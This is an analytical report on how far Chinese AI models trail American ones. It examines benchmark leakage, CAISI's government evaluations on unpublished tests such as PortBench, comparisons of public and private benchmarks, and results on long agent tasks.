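Few studies have put models from both countries through the same leakage tests. Reddy M and Karmakar did so in March 2026, though with models that were already old. They used MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. In one experiment they hid a wrong answer option and asked the model to reproduce it, and in another they removed a word from the question. They also had GPT-4o reword about 100 questions to describe key people or things indirectly instead of naming them.

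| Model | Country | Hidden option reproduced exactly | Missing word reproduced | Change in accuracy after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | US | 15.6% | 62.1% | +0.6 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | US | 15.0% | 50.0% | -3.9 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | US | 13.1% | 54.3% | -14.6 points |
| DeepSeek-V3 | China | 19.9% | 60.0% | -6.2 points |
| Qwen3-235B | China | 21.4% | 57.8% | -14.6 points |

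The table leaves out DeepSeek-R1, which got only 29% of the original questions right and never reproduced an option or word exactly. These results seem to come from a fault in how the software read the model's answers.

The hidden options are the best evidence here, because a model is unlikely to produce the exact wording of a wrong answer unless it has seen the test. The two Chinese models reproduced about 21% of them and the three American ones about 15%. The difference is real but not large, and some of it could come from better guessing. The missing-word results are weaker evidence of leakage, since any good language model can often guess a word from its context. The rewording results are mixed, because Llama lost as much accuracy as Qwen3. GPT-4o may also have had an advantage on questions it had reworded itself.

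Reddy M and Karmakar also searched the web for 513 MMLU questions and found close matches with the correct answer for 13.8% of them. Labs in any country may pick these up if they collect training data from the web. Other tests have leaked into American models. A table in *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026), compiled from 2024 studies, marks Meta's Llama 3.1 8B as contaminated on six of seven multilingual tests and Google's Gemma 2 9B on all seven.

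Some people who know the Chinese models well still suspect that their developers train to the test more than American ones do. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, mentions many complaints that Alibaba had tuned Qwen 3.5 to benchmarks, though he says technical errors in Alibaba's own service might explain some of the model's odd behavior. He also thinks the leading American labs have a better sense of which abilities matter and that public tests are easier to overfit. Open-weight models trail by more on private tests than on public ones, which fits his view.

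But researchers can also find leakage more easily in Chinese models, because they can download Chinese base models and generate as much text as they like. Anthropic and OpenAI don't release the base versions of their leading models. A long list of Chinese cases is therefore partly a result of openness. Chinese labs also differ greatly from each other. Marking leaked questions as wrong lowered ERNIE's score by 16.6 points but the score of DeepSeek's model by only 1.5, a much bigger difference than any Reddy M and Karmakar found between the two countries.

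Leakage is common in both countries. It may be somewhat worse in Chinese models on average, but the evidence is too thin to justify subtracting a fixed amount from every Chinese score. Among the models at the center of the dispute, the strongest evidence of leakage is against K3.1 Pro, and it comes from one test. That problem can't explain the narrow gap in July 2026, because K3 showed few signs of it. To find out whether the countries differ, researchers would have to give the current Chinese and American flagship models the same altered tasks and compare how far their scores fall.

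## Government tests on unpublished tasks

Leakage is much less of a problem if the tester keeps the questions secret. CAISI, the US government's testing center, has included some secret tests in its evaluations of Chinese models since 2025. In spring 2026, it estimated that the best Chinese model was about eight months behind the American frontier. That summer, it put the next one about six months behind. These findings fit the fast-follower reading well, but CAISI belongs to one of the two competitors, and nobody else can run some of its tests.

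| Chinese models | Published | Capability tests | Unpublished tests | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | 13 | Some, built with partners | None given |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | 8 | None identified | None given |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | 9 | PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | 9 | PortBench | About 6 months |

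### The evaluations of 2025

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results. CAISI first compared three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes 19 benchmarks, 13 of them for performance. Some were public, and CAISI built others privately with universities and other federal agencies. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and computer security, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

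In December 2025, CAISI published results for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking on eight benchmarks. The first three in the table are agent tests, and the rest consist of questions with known answers.

| Test | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4 | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (security) | 65.6% | 66.7% | 50.5% | 36.7% |
| Cybench (security) | 73.5% | 46.9% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 63.0% | 66.7% | 56.2% | 54.8% |
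| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 89.8% | 90.2% | 89.3% | 89.0% |
| MMMLU (multilingual knowledge) | 87.7% | 83.8% | 83.2% | 82.2% |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9% | 78.8% | 83.8% | 79.3% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8% | 82.2% | 93.1% | 86.2% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9% | 66.7% | 84.3% | 77.6% |

Kimi K2 Thinking beat Opus 4, an older model, on GPQA and both mathematics tests but trailed it on all three agent tests. It was almost level with GPT-5 on MMLU-Pro but 33.5 points behind it on Cybench. Chinese models' results were therefore already uneven in 2025, even on tests that CAISI did not describe as secret.

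### DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in April 2026 and published the results on May 1. For the first time in the series, it also estimated a lag in months. The table lists the seven public tests first.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| FrontierScience (science) | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
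| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (security) | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| PortBench (software), unpublished | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning), semi-private | 79% | 63% | – | 46% |

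V4 Pro was close to GPT-5.5 on most of the public tests. It trailed by 6 points on GPQA-Diamond, 7 on SWE-Bench Verified and at most 3 on the three contest mathematics tests. It also beat Opus 4.6 on FrontierScience and all three mathematics tests. But it trailed GPT-5.5 by 34 points on PortBench and 33 on ARC-AGI-2, the two tests that CAISI calls held-out and uncontaminated.

In PortBench, hidden test cases check whether the rewritten program behaves like the original, and the score is the percentage of cases it passes. A partly working program earns partial credit, so V4 Pro's 44% does not mean it finished 44% of the programs.

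CAISI also compared its findings with DeepSeek's. On the tests in DeepSeek's technical report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old, but on CAISI's tests it performed like GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

DeepSeek's own technical paper put V4 "approximately 3 to 6 months" behind the best models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026). Its estimate therefore differed from the US government's by two to five months, not six. Chris McGuire, a fellow at the Council, thought the model was consistent with an American lead of about seven months and partly credited the chip controls for that lead.

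### Weights, budgets and the rating scale

CAISI gives each subject area, or domain, equal weight and divides that weight equally among its tests. V4 Pro's evaluation had five domains. If only the nine tests in the table counted, ARC-AGI-2 would get 20% of the total weight because it was the only test of abstract reasoning, and each mathematics test would get less than 7%.

These weights change the gap considerably. A simple average of the nine scores is 87% for GPT-5.5 and 72% for V4 Pro, a gap of 14 points when calculated before rounding. With equal weight for each domain, the averages are 83% and 63%, and the gap grows to 20 points. Weighting domains equally is reasonable, since otherwise a tester could shrink the gap by adding more mathematics contests that every model has nearly mastered. But there is no objective basis for giving abstract puzzles exactly as much weight as software engineering.

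CAISI's calculation used 16 benchmarks and 35 models. It estimated each model's ability and each question's difficulty together, much as the Epoch Capabilities Index does for whole benchmarks, but CAISI assumed that every question separates strong and weak models equally well. CAISI reports ability on a scale like chess ratings, where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task.

GPT-5.5 was rated 1,260 and V4 Pro 800. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times V4 Pro's. By the rating formula, GPT-5.5 has a 61% chance of solving a task that V4 Pro has a 10% chance of solving, and a 93% chance on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time.

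The odds ratio of 14 is higher than those on the individual tests where both models made mistakes, which are at most about 5. This is partly because each benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks, which lowers its odds ratio. Opus 4.6, rated 999, had about three times V4 Pro's odds. The small GPT-5.4 mini was rated 749, and its 95% interval overlaps V4 Pro's.

CAISI also limits how long a model may work on each task in its agent tests. The budget was one million "weighted" tokens per task for PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, and half a million for SWE-Bench Verified. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), each token the model writes counts as 1, each distinct token it reads counts as 0.23, and each token of total input, including repeats, counts as 0.02.

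The last part is needed because the software resends the growing work history to the model at every step. Suppose an agent writes 400,000 tokens and reads 800,000 distinct ones, but repetition brings its total input to 20 million. It has used 400,000 + 184,000 + 400,000 = 984,000 weighted tokens and must stop almost immediately.

Equal token budgets prevent a developer from raising a model's score by using more computing time, but they don't equalize cost. V4 Pro's output cost $3.48 per million tokens, compared with $4.50 for GPT-5.4 mini, so an equal budget in dollars would have let V4 Pro generate more tokens.

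### GLM-5.2 and the six-month estimate

CAISI finished testing Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on July 8, 2026, and published the results on July 17. It judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June, and that it was similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
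| GPQA-Diamond | 91.4% | 90.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% |
| FrontierScience | 74.5% | 73.5% | 79.5% | 79.0% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 98.6% | 97.1% | 97.1% | 100.0% |
| PUMaC 2024 | 95.5% | 96.4% | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| SMT 2025 | 97.8% | 95.7% | 95.7% | 98.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 75.3% | 73.6% | 87.1% | 81.0% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 39.3% | 32% | 48.4% | 70.5% |
| ExploitBench (security) | 21.4% | – | 38.1% | 40.7% |
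| PortBench, unpublished | 41.7% | 43.8% | 60.7% | 78.0% |

GLM-5.2 was effectively level with Opus 4.8 on GPQA-Diamond, with scores half a point apart, but 19 points behind on PortBench. CAISI gives error margins of 4.5 points for GLM-5.2's PortBench score and 4.0 for Opus 4.8's. If these are standard errors, as they are in CAISI's charts, the PortBench gap is about three times its standard error and very unlikely to be due to chance.

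Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but CAISI reported that the model was significantly weaker than even Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 80.1% on PortBench, slightly above GPT-5.5.

The fall in the gap from eight months to six is weak evidence that China was catching up. Outside computer security, GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro always scored within about two points of each other, and V4 Pro did slightly better on PortBench. Yet CAISI matched V4 Pro with GPT-5 and GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2, which came out four months after GPT-5.

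CAISI had also changed the tests. The second calculation added ExploitBench and apparently dropped ARC-AGI-2, one of the tests on which V4 Pro had been furthest behind. It used 15 benchmarks, and those that CAISI describes add up to 15 without ARC-AGI-2. These changes could account for some of the two months.

CAISI's later assessments covered only computer security. In July it tested Kimi K3 with the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). According to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that in September CAISI called Z.ai's GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist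 Party cited that finding in November in arguing that the US could no longer assume a safe six-month lead in such areas.

CAISI's published estimates give no general lag for K3 or K3.1 Pro, the two models behind most of the claims that China has caught up. A security assessment cannot replace a general one because the two can give different lags. CAISI estimated that GLM-5.2 was six months behind overall but only about four months behind in security.

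### Can an American agency judge the race?

CAISI has a conflict of interest because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also includes BIS, the agency that writes the chip controls. When the first DeepSeek evaluation came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* said CAISI "likely has its own political agenda".

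It is less clear which result such an agenda would favor. A long lag makes the controls look effective, while a short one supports the case for tightening them. Politics could also affect which results the public sees. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek R1 within a week of its release, but that the results then sat for months because Commerce's leadership could not decide what to do with them.

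CAISI's wording can also be harsher than its results. It called Kimi K2 Thinking only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, "in particular" in security and mathematics, but K2 Thinking scored almost 14 points higher than V3.1 on CVE-Bench, a security test.

But CAISI has also published results unfavorable to American companies. It found V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American model in price and ability, on five of seven tests. Its estimates are also fairly close to those of other groups. Epoch AI's September data put Kimi K2.6, released in the same month as V4 Pro, 6.4 months behind. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* likewise found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 on short, narrow security tasks. UK AISI is a separate institution, though not a neutral one, since Britain is an American ally.

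The objection that the tests are secret is harder to answer. In an online discussion titled *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*, one commenter mocked "benchmarks that only the US government can run" but thought it more likely that DeepSeek had tuned V4 Pro to public tests. The complaint applies to PortBench, about which CAISI had published only a short description by July, but not to ARC-AGI-2, which comes from the ARC Prize Foundation and on which V4 Pro trailed by nearly as much.

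PortBench may also be less secret from American developers than from Chinese ones, because CAISI had to send the tasks to OpenAI's and Anthropic's closed models through cloud services. There is no evidence that either company trained on the tasks, and CAISI would not have needed to send the hidden test cases with them.

CAISI says that it committed to its tests before seeing the results. If so, it didn't try many tests and keep the ones on which V4 Pro did badly. It could still have favored areas where it expected V4 Pro to lag, because the 2025 evaluations had already found the largest gaps in software and security. One of CAISI's charts does select tests by result, showing the tests DeepSeek chose beside those from CAISI's suite on which V4 Pro lagged, but the eight-month estimate uses the whole suite.

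A single test setup could also suit some models better than others. CAISI gave every model the same simple agent program, whereas developers usually tune their models and agent software to each other. Prompts can affect scores even on ordinary questions. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI used Z.ai's own prompt for the three mathematics tests. Without it, the scores were 5–10% lower, a bigger difference than the gap between GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 on any of the three.

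To treat the Chinese models fairly, CAISI used the developers' recommended settings and the maximum level of reasoning. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond and Z.ai's scores for GLM-5.2 on GPQA-Diamond and AIME 2026. These checks make a faulty installation unlikely. But both tests require a single answer to each question, so they can't show whether the agent program lowered the models' scores on PortBench, where the gap was much larger.

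For the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI also switched off the American models' system-level safeguards when it measured capability. These safeguards are filters outside the model that block certain requests, and the public versions include them. CAISI wanted to measure the models' best performance, which is sensible for comparing developers. Customers using the public versions might see a smaller gap, especially in security.

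The last objection concerns the trend. The Decoder contrasted the widening gap on CAISI's chart with the steady gap on the Artificial Analysis index. In its text, CAISI describes a steady lag of about eight months, but the gap in points can grow while the lag stays the same.

The gap also grew on Epoch AI's scale until May 2026, then shrank when Kimi K3 came out, so CAISI's spring chart may show it near its widest. The choice of tests could also explain some of the disagreement, since CAISI gives security a full share of the total score and Artificial Analysis has no separate category for it.

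### Secrecy or a different kind of task?

The wide gaps on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 suggest that leakage had raised V4 Pro's public scores, but these are also different kinds of tests from most of the public ones. PortBench requires a long series of correct decisions about a whole program, and ARC-AGI-2 uses abstract puzzles that depend little on knowledge. A model could therefore do worse on them even if it had never seen leaked questions from the public tests.

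GPT-5.4 mini comes from the same developer as GPT-5.5, so comparing them helps separate the two explanations. The table shows GPT-5.5's odds of success divided by each weaker model's, based on CAISI's rounded scores. PortBench gives partial credit, so its ratios are only a rough guide.

| Test | Public? | GPT-5.5 against DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 against GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierScience | Yes | 1.3 | 1.3 |
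| SWE-Bench Verified | Yes | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Yes | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Yes | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| PortBench | No | 4.5 | 5.1 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Semi-private | 4.4 | – |

The two columns are strikingly similar. OpenAI's small model was also close to GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified and far behind on PortBench, so V4 Pro's pattern of scores needs no explanation peculiar to Chinese developers. It may simply be what a weaker model looks like on these tests. The widest gap was also on a public test, CTF-Archive-Diamond. (CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score there from a sample of the tasks.)

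Leakage could still have played a part, since OpenAI found that leading American models had been exposed to material from SWE-Bench Verified. The comparison with GPT-5.4 mini therefore counts against the idea that only Chinese scores are inflated, but not against the idea that leakage raised scores generally and narrowed the gaps on public benchmarks.

Opus 4.8 led GLM-5.2 by 19 points on PortBench, the secret software test, and by only 12 on the public SWE-Bench Verified, but the odds ratio was about 2.2 on both. By that measure, GLM-5.2 was no further behind Opus 4.8 on the secret test than on the public one. Only the comparison with GPT-5.5 shows a large difference between the tests, with an odds ratio of 5.0 on PortBench and 1.4 on SWE-Bench Verified.

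PortBench may also measure something OpenAI's models are unusually good at. Anthropic's PortBench score barely changed between Opus 4.6 (60%) and Opus 4.8 (60.7%), although its SWE-Bench Verified score rose from 79% to 87%. Either PortBench misses much of what Anthropic improved, or some of the gain on the public test did not carry over to new work. CAISI could find out more by publishing half of PortBench's programs and keeping the other half private. If later models improved mainly on the published half, leakage would be the likely cause. If they still trailed equally on both halves, the difficulty would lie in the work itself.

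## Public and private benchmarks compared

CAISI had PortBench results for only a few models, so it couldn't tell whether Chinese models generally do worse on secret questions. *How far behind are open models* comes closer to an answer by comparing open-weight models with closed ones on nine public and eight private benchmarks, with about 110 data points in total. Open models were four to six months behind the closed frontier on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones, according to the results, which AI researcher Håvard Tveit Ihle announced in May 2026.

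China's lag was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and then grew on both public and private benchmarks. No benchmark belongs to both groups, so a single faulty test can't have produced both trends. Counting only Chinese open models gives nearly the same results for the period since July 2024.

### How the clock works

For most benchmarks, the researchers set thresholds at 5%, 10%, 15% and so on, and measure the time between the first closed model to pass each threshold and the first open model to pass it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview, released on September 12, 2024, passed several thresholds. DeepSeek R1, released on January 20, 2025, passed several of the same ones, a gap of 130 days, or 4.3 months. If the same two models determine the gap at several thresholds on one benchmark, the researchers count them only once. They date each gap by the open model's release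 and leave out thresholds that only closed models have passed.

However, Ihle's clock method tends to give longer lags than the usual backward-looking method, because a much-improved model passes several thresholds at once, and closed models may have passed the lowest of them long before. A reader asked Ihle what would happen if DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, officially scored 40% on ARC-AGI-2. By the reader's count, which Ihle thought sounded right, that score would stop some clocks that had run for five months and others that had run for eight or nine. The backward-looking method would give a lag of five months because it uses only the highest threshold passed, while Ihle's method would also count the longer times.

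Ihle says this keeps today's lag comparable with earlier ones. But it makes the study's figure of eight to ten months hard to compare with Epoch AI's 5.3 months for Kimi K3. The comparison between public and private tests is more reliable, since the researchers measured the lag the same way for both.

### What could distort the result

| Weakness | Tests most affected | Effect on the measured lag |
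|---|---|---|
| A strong open model is missing | Both kinds | Too long |
| A strong closed model is missing | Both kinds | Too short |
| Closed models get more chances at a lucky score | Both kinds | Too long |
| Outside companies run open models badly | Private | Too long |
| American developers have seen some private tasks | Private | Too long |
| Developers report their own open models' scores | Public | Too short |
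| An AI model judged which data points to keep | Both kinds | Unclear |
| Private tests cover different skills | Private | Unclear |

Few benchmarks test every important model from both countries. The researchers rejected a data point if a missing model would probably have changed the lag significantly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 made these judgments and wrote nearly all the code. The researchers overruled it in some cases, always to keep data points it had rejected. They published its reasons, so others can check them, but without redoing the work, nobody can tell whether its mistakes would make the measured lag too long or too short.

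Luck affects the measured lag between closed and open models because the first model past a threshold has often scored a little above its real ability. Suppose the best score on a test rises by two points a month. A closed model that gains two points by luck will pass the threshold a month early, and the lag will be counted from then. Open models get lucky too, but closed models have more chances if a tester runs more of them.

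Poor hosting could matter more. Testers who want to keep their questions private avoid sending them to Chinese developers. Instead, Epoch AI, Ihle's team and METR, which measures the length of tasks that models can complete, run open models through other companies that promise not to keep the data. Some of these companies may run the models slightly worse than the developer would, and small faults are hard to detect.

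In the same example, a fault that lowered an open model's score by four points would add two months to the lag. Faults would have to lower scores by around eight points on average to explain the whole difference of about four months between public and private tests. Hosting is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because CAISI itself ran DeepSeek V4 Pro and still found large gaps on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2.

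Some of the private tests are only partly private. OpenAI has access to many of the FrontierMath problems, and testers send ARC-AGI tasks to closed models through their developers' own services. If this raised American scores, measurements of how long Chinese models took to match them start too early and overstate the lag.

Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* allows a rough check of whether access to FrontierMath problems inflated OpenAI's score. Of the benchmark's hardest problems, GPT-5.2 Pro solved five of the 28 that OpenAI had access to (18%) and ten of the 20 that Epoch AI had held back (50%). If access had helped much, one would expect a higher score on the first group. The held-back problems may have been easier, and the samples are small, but this result gives no reason to think that the score was inflated.

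An independent tester ran every model in the same way on only three of the nine public tests. Developers themselves reported about 70% of the scores for GSM8K, a school arithmetic test. For Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, every score that marked the end of a lag was self-reported. Developers of both open and closed models choose flattering settings, so self-reporting shortens the measured lag only if it helps open models more.

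The hardest problem is that the private tests also measure different things from the public ones. The gap was largest on reasoning tests, but all three were private, so the data can't separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of the skill being tested. Public mathematics tests such as MATH Level 5 and the mock AIME contain school competition problems, whereas FrontierMath contains research problems. A better experiment would compare scores on each public test with scores on a private copy of similar difficulty. GSM1k is such a copy for school arithmetic.

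The researchers suspect that developers of open models filter test questions out of their training data less thoroughly, train their models specifically to score well on the tests, or both. They also speculate that open models trail by even more on real work, because the large closed labs have more varied data and more customer feedback.

Several known distortions make the private lag look too long or the public lag too short, so the true difference is probably smaller than four months. WeirdML, SimpleBench and METR's tests are the best for checking the difference, because a single independent team runs each one and no developer is known to have special access.

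### Other clocks show a different trend

*How far behind is open-source AI?* uses a similar time-based measure but finds the opposite trend. For each open model that set a record on the Artificial Analysis index, it measures how much earlier a closed model had reached the same score. The lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024. It was 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and 3.4 months for GLM-5.2 in June.

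CAISI put the same DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind leading US models. The estimates differ partly because Artificial Analysis emphasizes agent tasks and short coding problems. This measure also counts only the highest score each model reached, so it leaves out the older gaps that Ihle's method includes.

SemiAnalysis also measured the gap in months when it compared open and closed models across three periods. Cloutier and colleagues found that open models took 8.5 months to close the first gap of the reasoning period, and that in the next period Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. They concluded that the time needed to catch up with the first closed model had halved with each period.

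That conclusion depends on the end date used to measure the gap. Both studies count from o1-preview, but Ihle's team ended several of its measurements in January 2025, when R1 passed individual thresholds. Cloutier and colleagues ended theirs in May, when an updated R1 closed the gap on their combined score. A gap of 4.8 months would be no improvement on Ihle's 4.3 months. GLM-5.2 also took six months to pass GPT-5.2, which scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same tests.

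On Epoch AI's capability scale, China's lag grew between R1's release and January 2026 and then shrank, which gives some support to both sides. Ihle's team found that the gap was growing, but they published before GLM-5.2, K3 and K3.1 Pro came out, so their finding may already be out of date.

### FrontierMath, WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2

Kimi K3's weakest known results are in mathematics. FrontierMath contains 338 original problems written and checked by mathematicians, and models can run code while working on them. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a researcher in the right field would need several hours for a typical problem and several days for the hardest. Epoch AI has published only 12 of the problems.

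The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that K3 scored about 39% on Tier 4, the hardest group of math problems, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models scored close to 90%. Tier 4 has 41 private problems, so K3 solved about 16 and the best American models about 37. K3's first place in Arena's front-end coding ranking was therefore a poor predictor of its math performance.

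On FrontierMath, scaling01 noted, K3 also trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, which was released seven months earlier. K3's lag in mathematics was therefore at least seven months, close to what Ihle's team found on private tests. Bad hosting by outside companies probably didn't cause these results, because those companies could hardly have been running the model yet. The results appeared within days of K3's launch, and Axios reported that Moonshot did not plan to release the weights until July 27.

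GPT-5.2 Pro's original FrontierMath Tier 4 score of 31% is not directly comparable with K3's 39%, because the two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. It corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed seven others.

*WeirdML*, which Ihle runs, gives models unusual machine-learning tasks. In one, the model gets 512 points, many of them noise, and has to write a program that can tell whether the rest form a circle, a star or another shape. The model gets five attempts and sees its accuracy after each one. Its score is its best accuracy from the five attempts, averaged over repeated runs and 17 tasks. Ihle has publicly described six of the tasks and keeps the details of the others secret.

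Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, scored 42.1%, according to AIgazine. It beat Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4, then only a few months old. But Ihle later described a slightly higher score, 43.2%, as comparable to OpenAI's o1, which was almost a year old when K2 Thinking came out. The lag measured from the first closed model to reach a score can therefore be long even when the open model beats much newer closed ones. GPT-5.3, from early 2026, scored 79.3%.

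GLM-5.2 did better in June 2026. In a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, Ihle called it the clear best open model on WeirdML and said GLM was improving faster than he had expected. GLM-5.2 still ranked only 16th, behind versions of GPT-5.2 from six months earlier. Mowshowitz thought it was around the level of Claude Opus 4.7 on traditional benchmarks but worse on tests that are harder to train for. He called it somewhat tuned to benchmarks, "but not excessively".

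SimpleBench, another private test in Ihle's study, comes from the AI Explained team, which averages five runs on a secret set of questions. The study uses SimpleBench to illustrate its method, which times each threshold separately.

When Ihle's study came out, the most recent official ARC-AGI-2 result for a Chinese model was Kimi K2.5's, from January 2026. A reader pointed out that Kimi K2.5 had scored below Grok 4, released in July 2025, which implies a lag of more than six months. CAISI's later result for DeepSeek V4 Pro is hard to compare with the official results, because CAISI's scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were about six points below their official scores. V4 Pro might also have scored higher under the official conditions.

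Interconnects describes open models as "very far behind" on both WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2. It presumes that Chinese labs focus slightly more on benchmarks than American ones, because they want to look close to the frontier, but says it would be naive to explain their success that way.

Other recent estimates of the lag fall between Ihle's public and private estimates. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly (published in September 2026) and six to seven months in computer security (published in October). The furniture test uses 60 photos, and its top score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, so a model seven months behind could rank much lower.

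### Private tests on which Chinese models keep up

AA-Briefcase is the clearest exception. Artificial Analysis keeps the benchmark's 91 scored tasks private and has published only a separate example project. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports a July 2026 rating of 1,543 for K3, between Fable 5 at 1,574 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 1,501. By the usual rating formula, Fable 5 would win about 54% of comparisons with K3. Moonshot's previous model, K2.6, was rated 816.

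K3 needed an average of 56 minutes per task to do this well, about two and a half times as long as Fable 5. Artificial Analysis seems to have tested it through Moonshot's own service, which avoids the risk of another provider running the model badly but also means Moonshot's computers received the tasks.

By early December, several American developers had moved ahead. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led with 1,811, Alibaba's Qwen4 Max had 1,685 and Kimi K3.1 Pro had 1,672. With each model counted once, the two Chinese models ranked sixth and seventh. But K3.1 Pro, released in October, was slightly ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, released in September. No model from before September had scored as high as K3.1 Pro, so it was less than two months behind when it came out. Keeping tasks secret evidently isn't enough on its own to produce a measured gap of eight to ten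 months.

Surge AI, a data company, has several newer tests, and their results vary just as much. Antidote ranks everyday answers that doctors, lawyers and engineers have checked. GDP.xlsx tests reasoning about professional spreadsheets, and sudo L7 tests the judgment of coding agents in unfamiliar systems. The November 2026 scores below come from Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page.

| Test | Best American model | Best Chinese model tested |
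|---|---|---|
| Antidote | Claude Fable 5: 1,099 | Kimi K3: 1,077 |
| GDP.xlsx | Gemini 4 Argon: 38.3% | GLM-5.3: 21.4% |
| sudo L7 | Claude Sonnet 5.5: 50.6% | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Qwen 3.8 Max: 16.7% |

The 95% intervals for Fable 5 and K3 on Antidote overlap, so the two models may be equally good. However, the ranking doesn't include the newest American flagship models. GLM-5.3 was far behind Gemini on spreadsheets but only 1.5 points behind GPT-6 Astra.

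The gap on sudo L7 is huge, but it isn't simply between countries. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Meta's Muse Wonder both scored 16.1%, slightly below the two Chinese models. Google and Meta have plenty of chips, so scarce compute can't be the only reason for a low score on this test.

### Open models as a stand-in for Chinese ones

Most of these lags measure how far open models trail closed ones. Closed models are a good stand-in for American ones, because Epoch AI found that every frontier model from 2023 to late 2025 was American, but open models are a less exact stand-in for Chinese ones.

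Some strong open models are American. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, for example, was the best open model on WeirdML when Kimi K2 Thinking came out. Including such models can only make China's lag look shorter, because they may reach a given score before any Chinese model does. Until Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, the lag in Ihle's study was notably longer if one counted only Chinese open models. The choice has made little difference since.

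Excluding closed Chinese models causes the opposite error. Alibaba launched Qwen4 Max in November 2026 without releasing its weights, so a study of open models would leave it out even if it were the best Chinese model. It scored 13 points above K3.1 Pro on AA-Briefcase, although their margins of error overlap.

A model can also start closed and become open later. Moonshot planned this for K3, and Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 because of its hacking abilities, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Such delays lengthen the measured lag if researchers date a model from the release of its weights. The more often Chinese labs delay or withhold weights, the less useful a comparison of open and closed models will be for measuring the gap between the two countries.

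## Long tasks and agent work

PortBench, sudo L7 and AA-Briefcase all test models on long tasks. Chinese models trailed badly on the first two and came close to the top on the third. If long tasks take more compute to learn, the fast-follower reading predicts that Chinese models will fall further behind as tasks get longer. Some results fit this, but several of the best ones don't.

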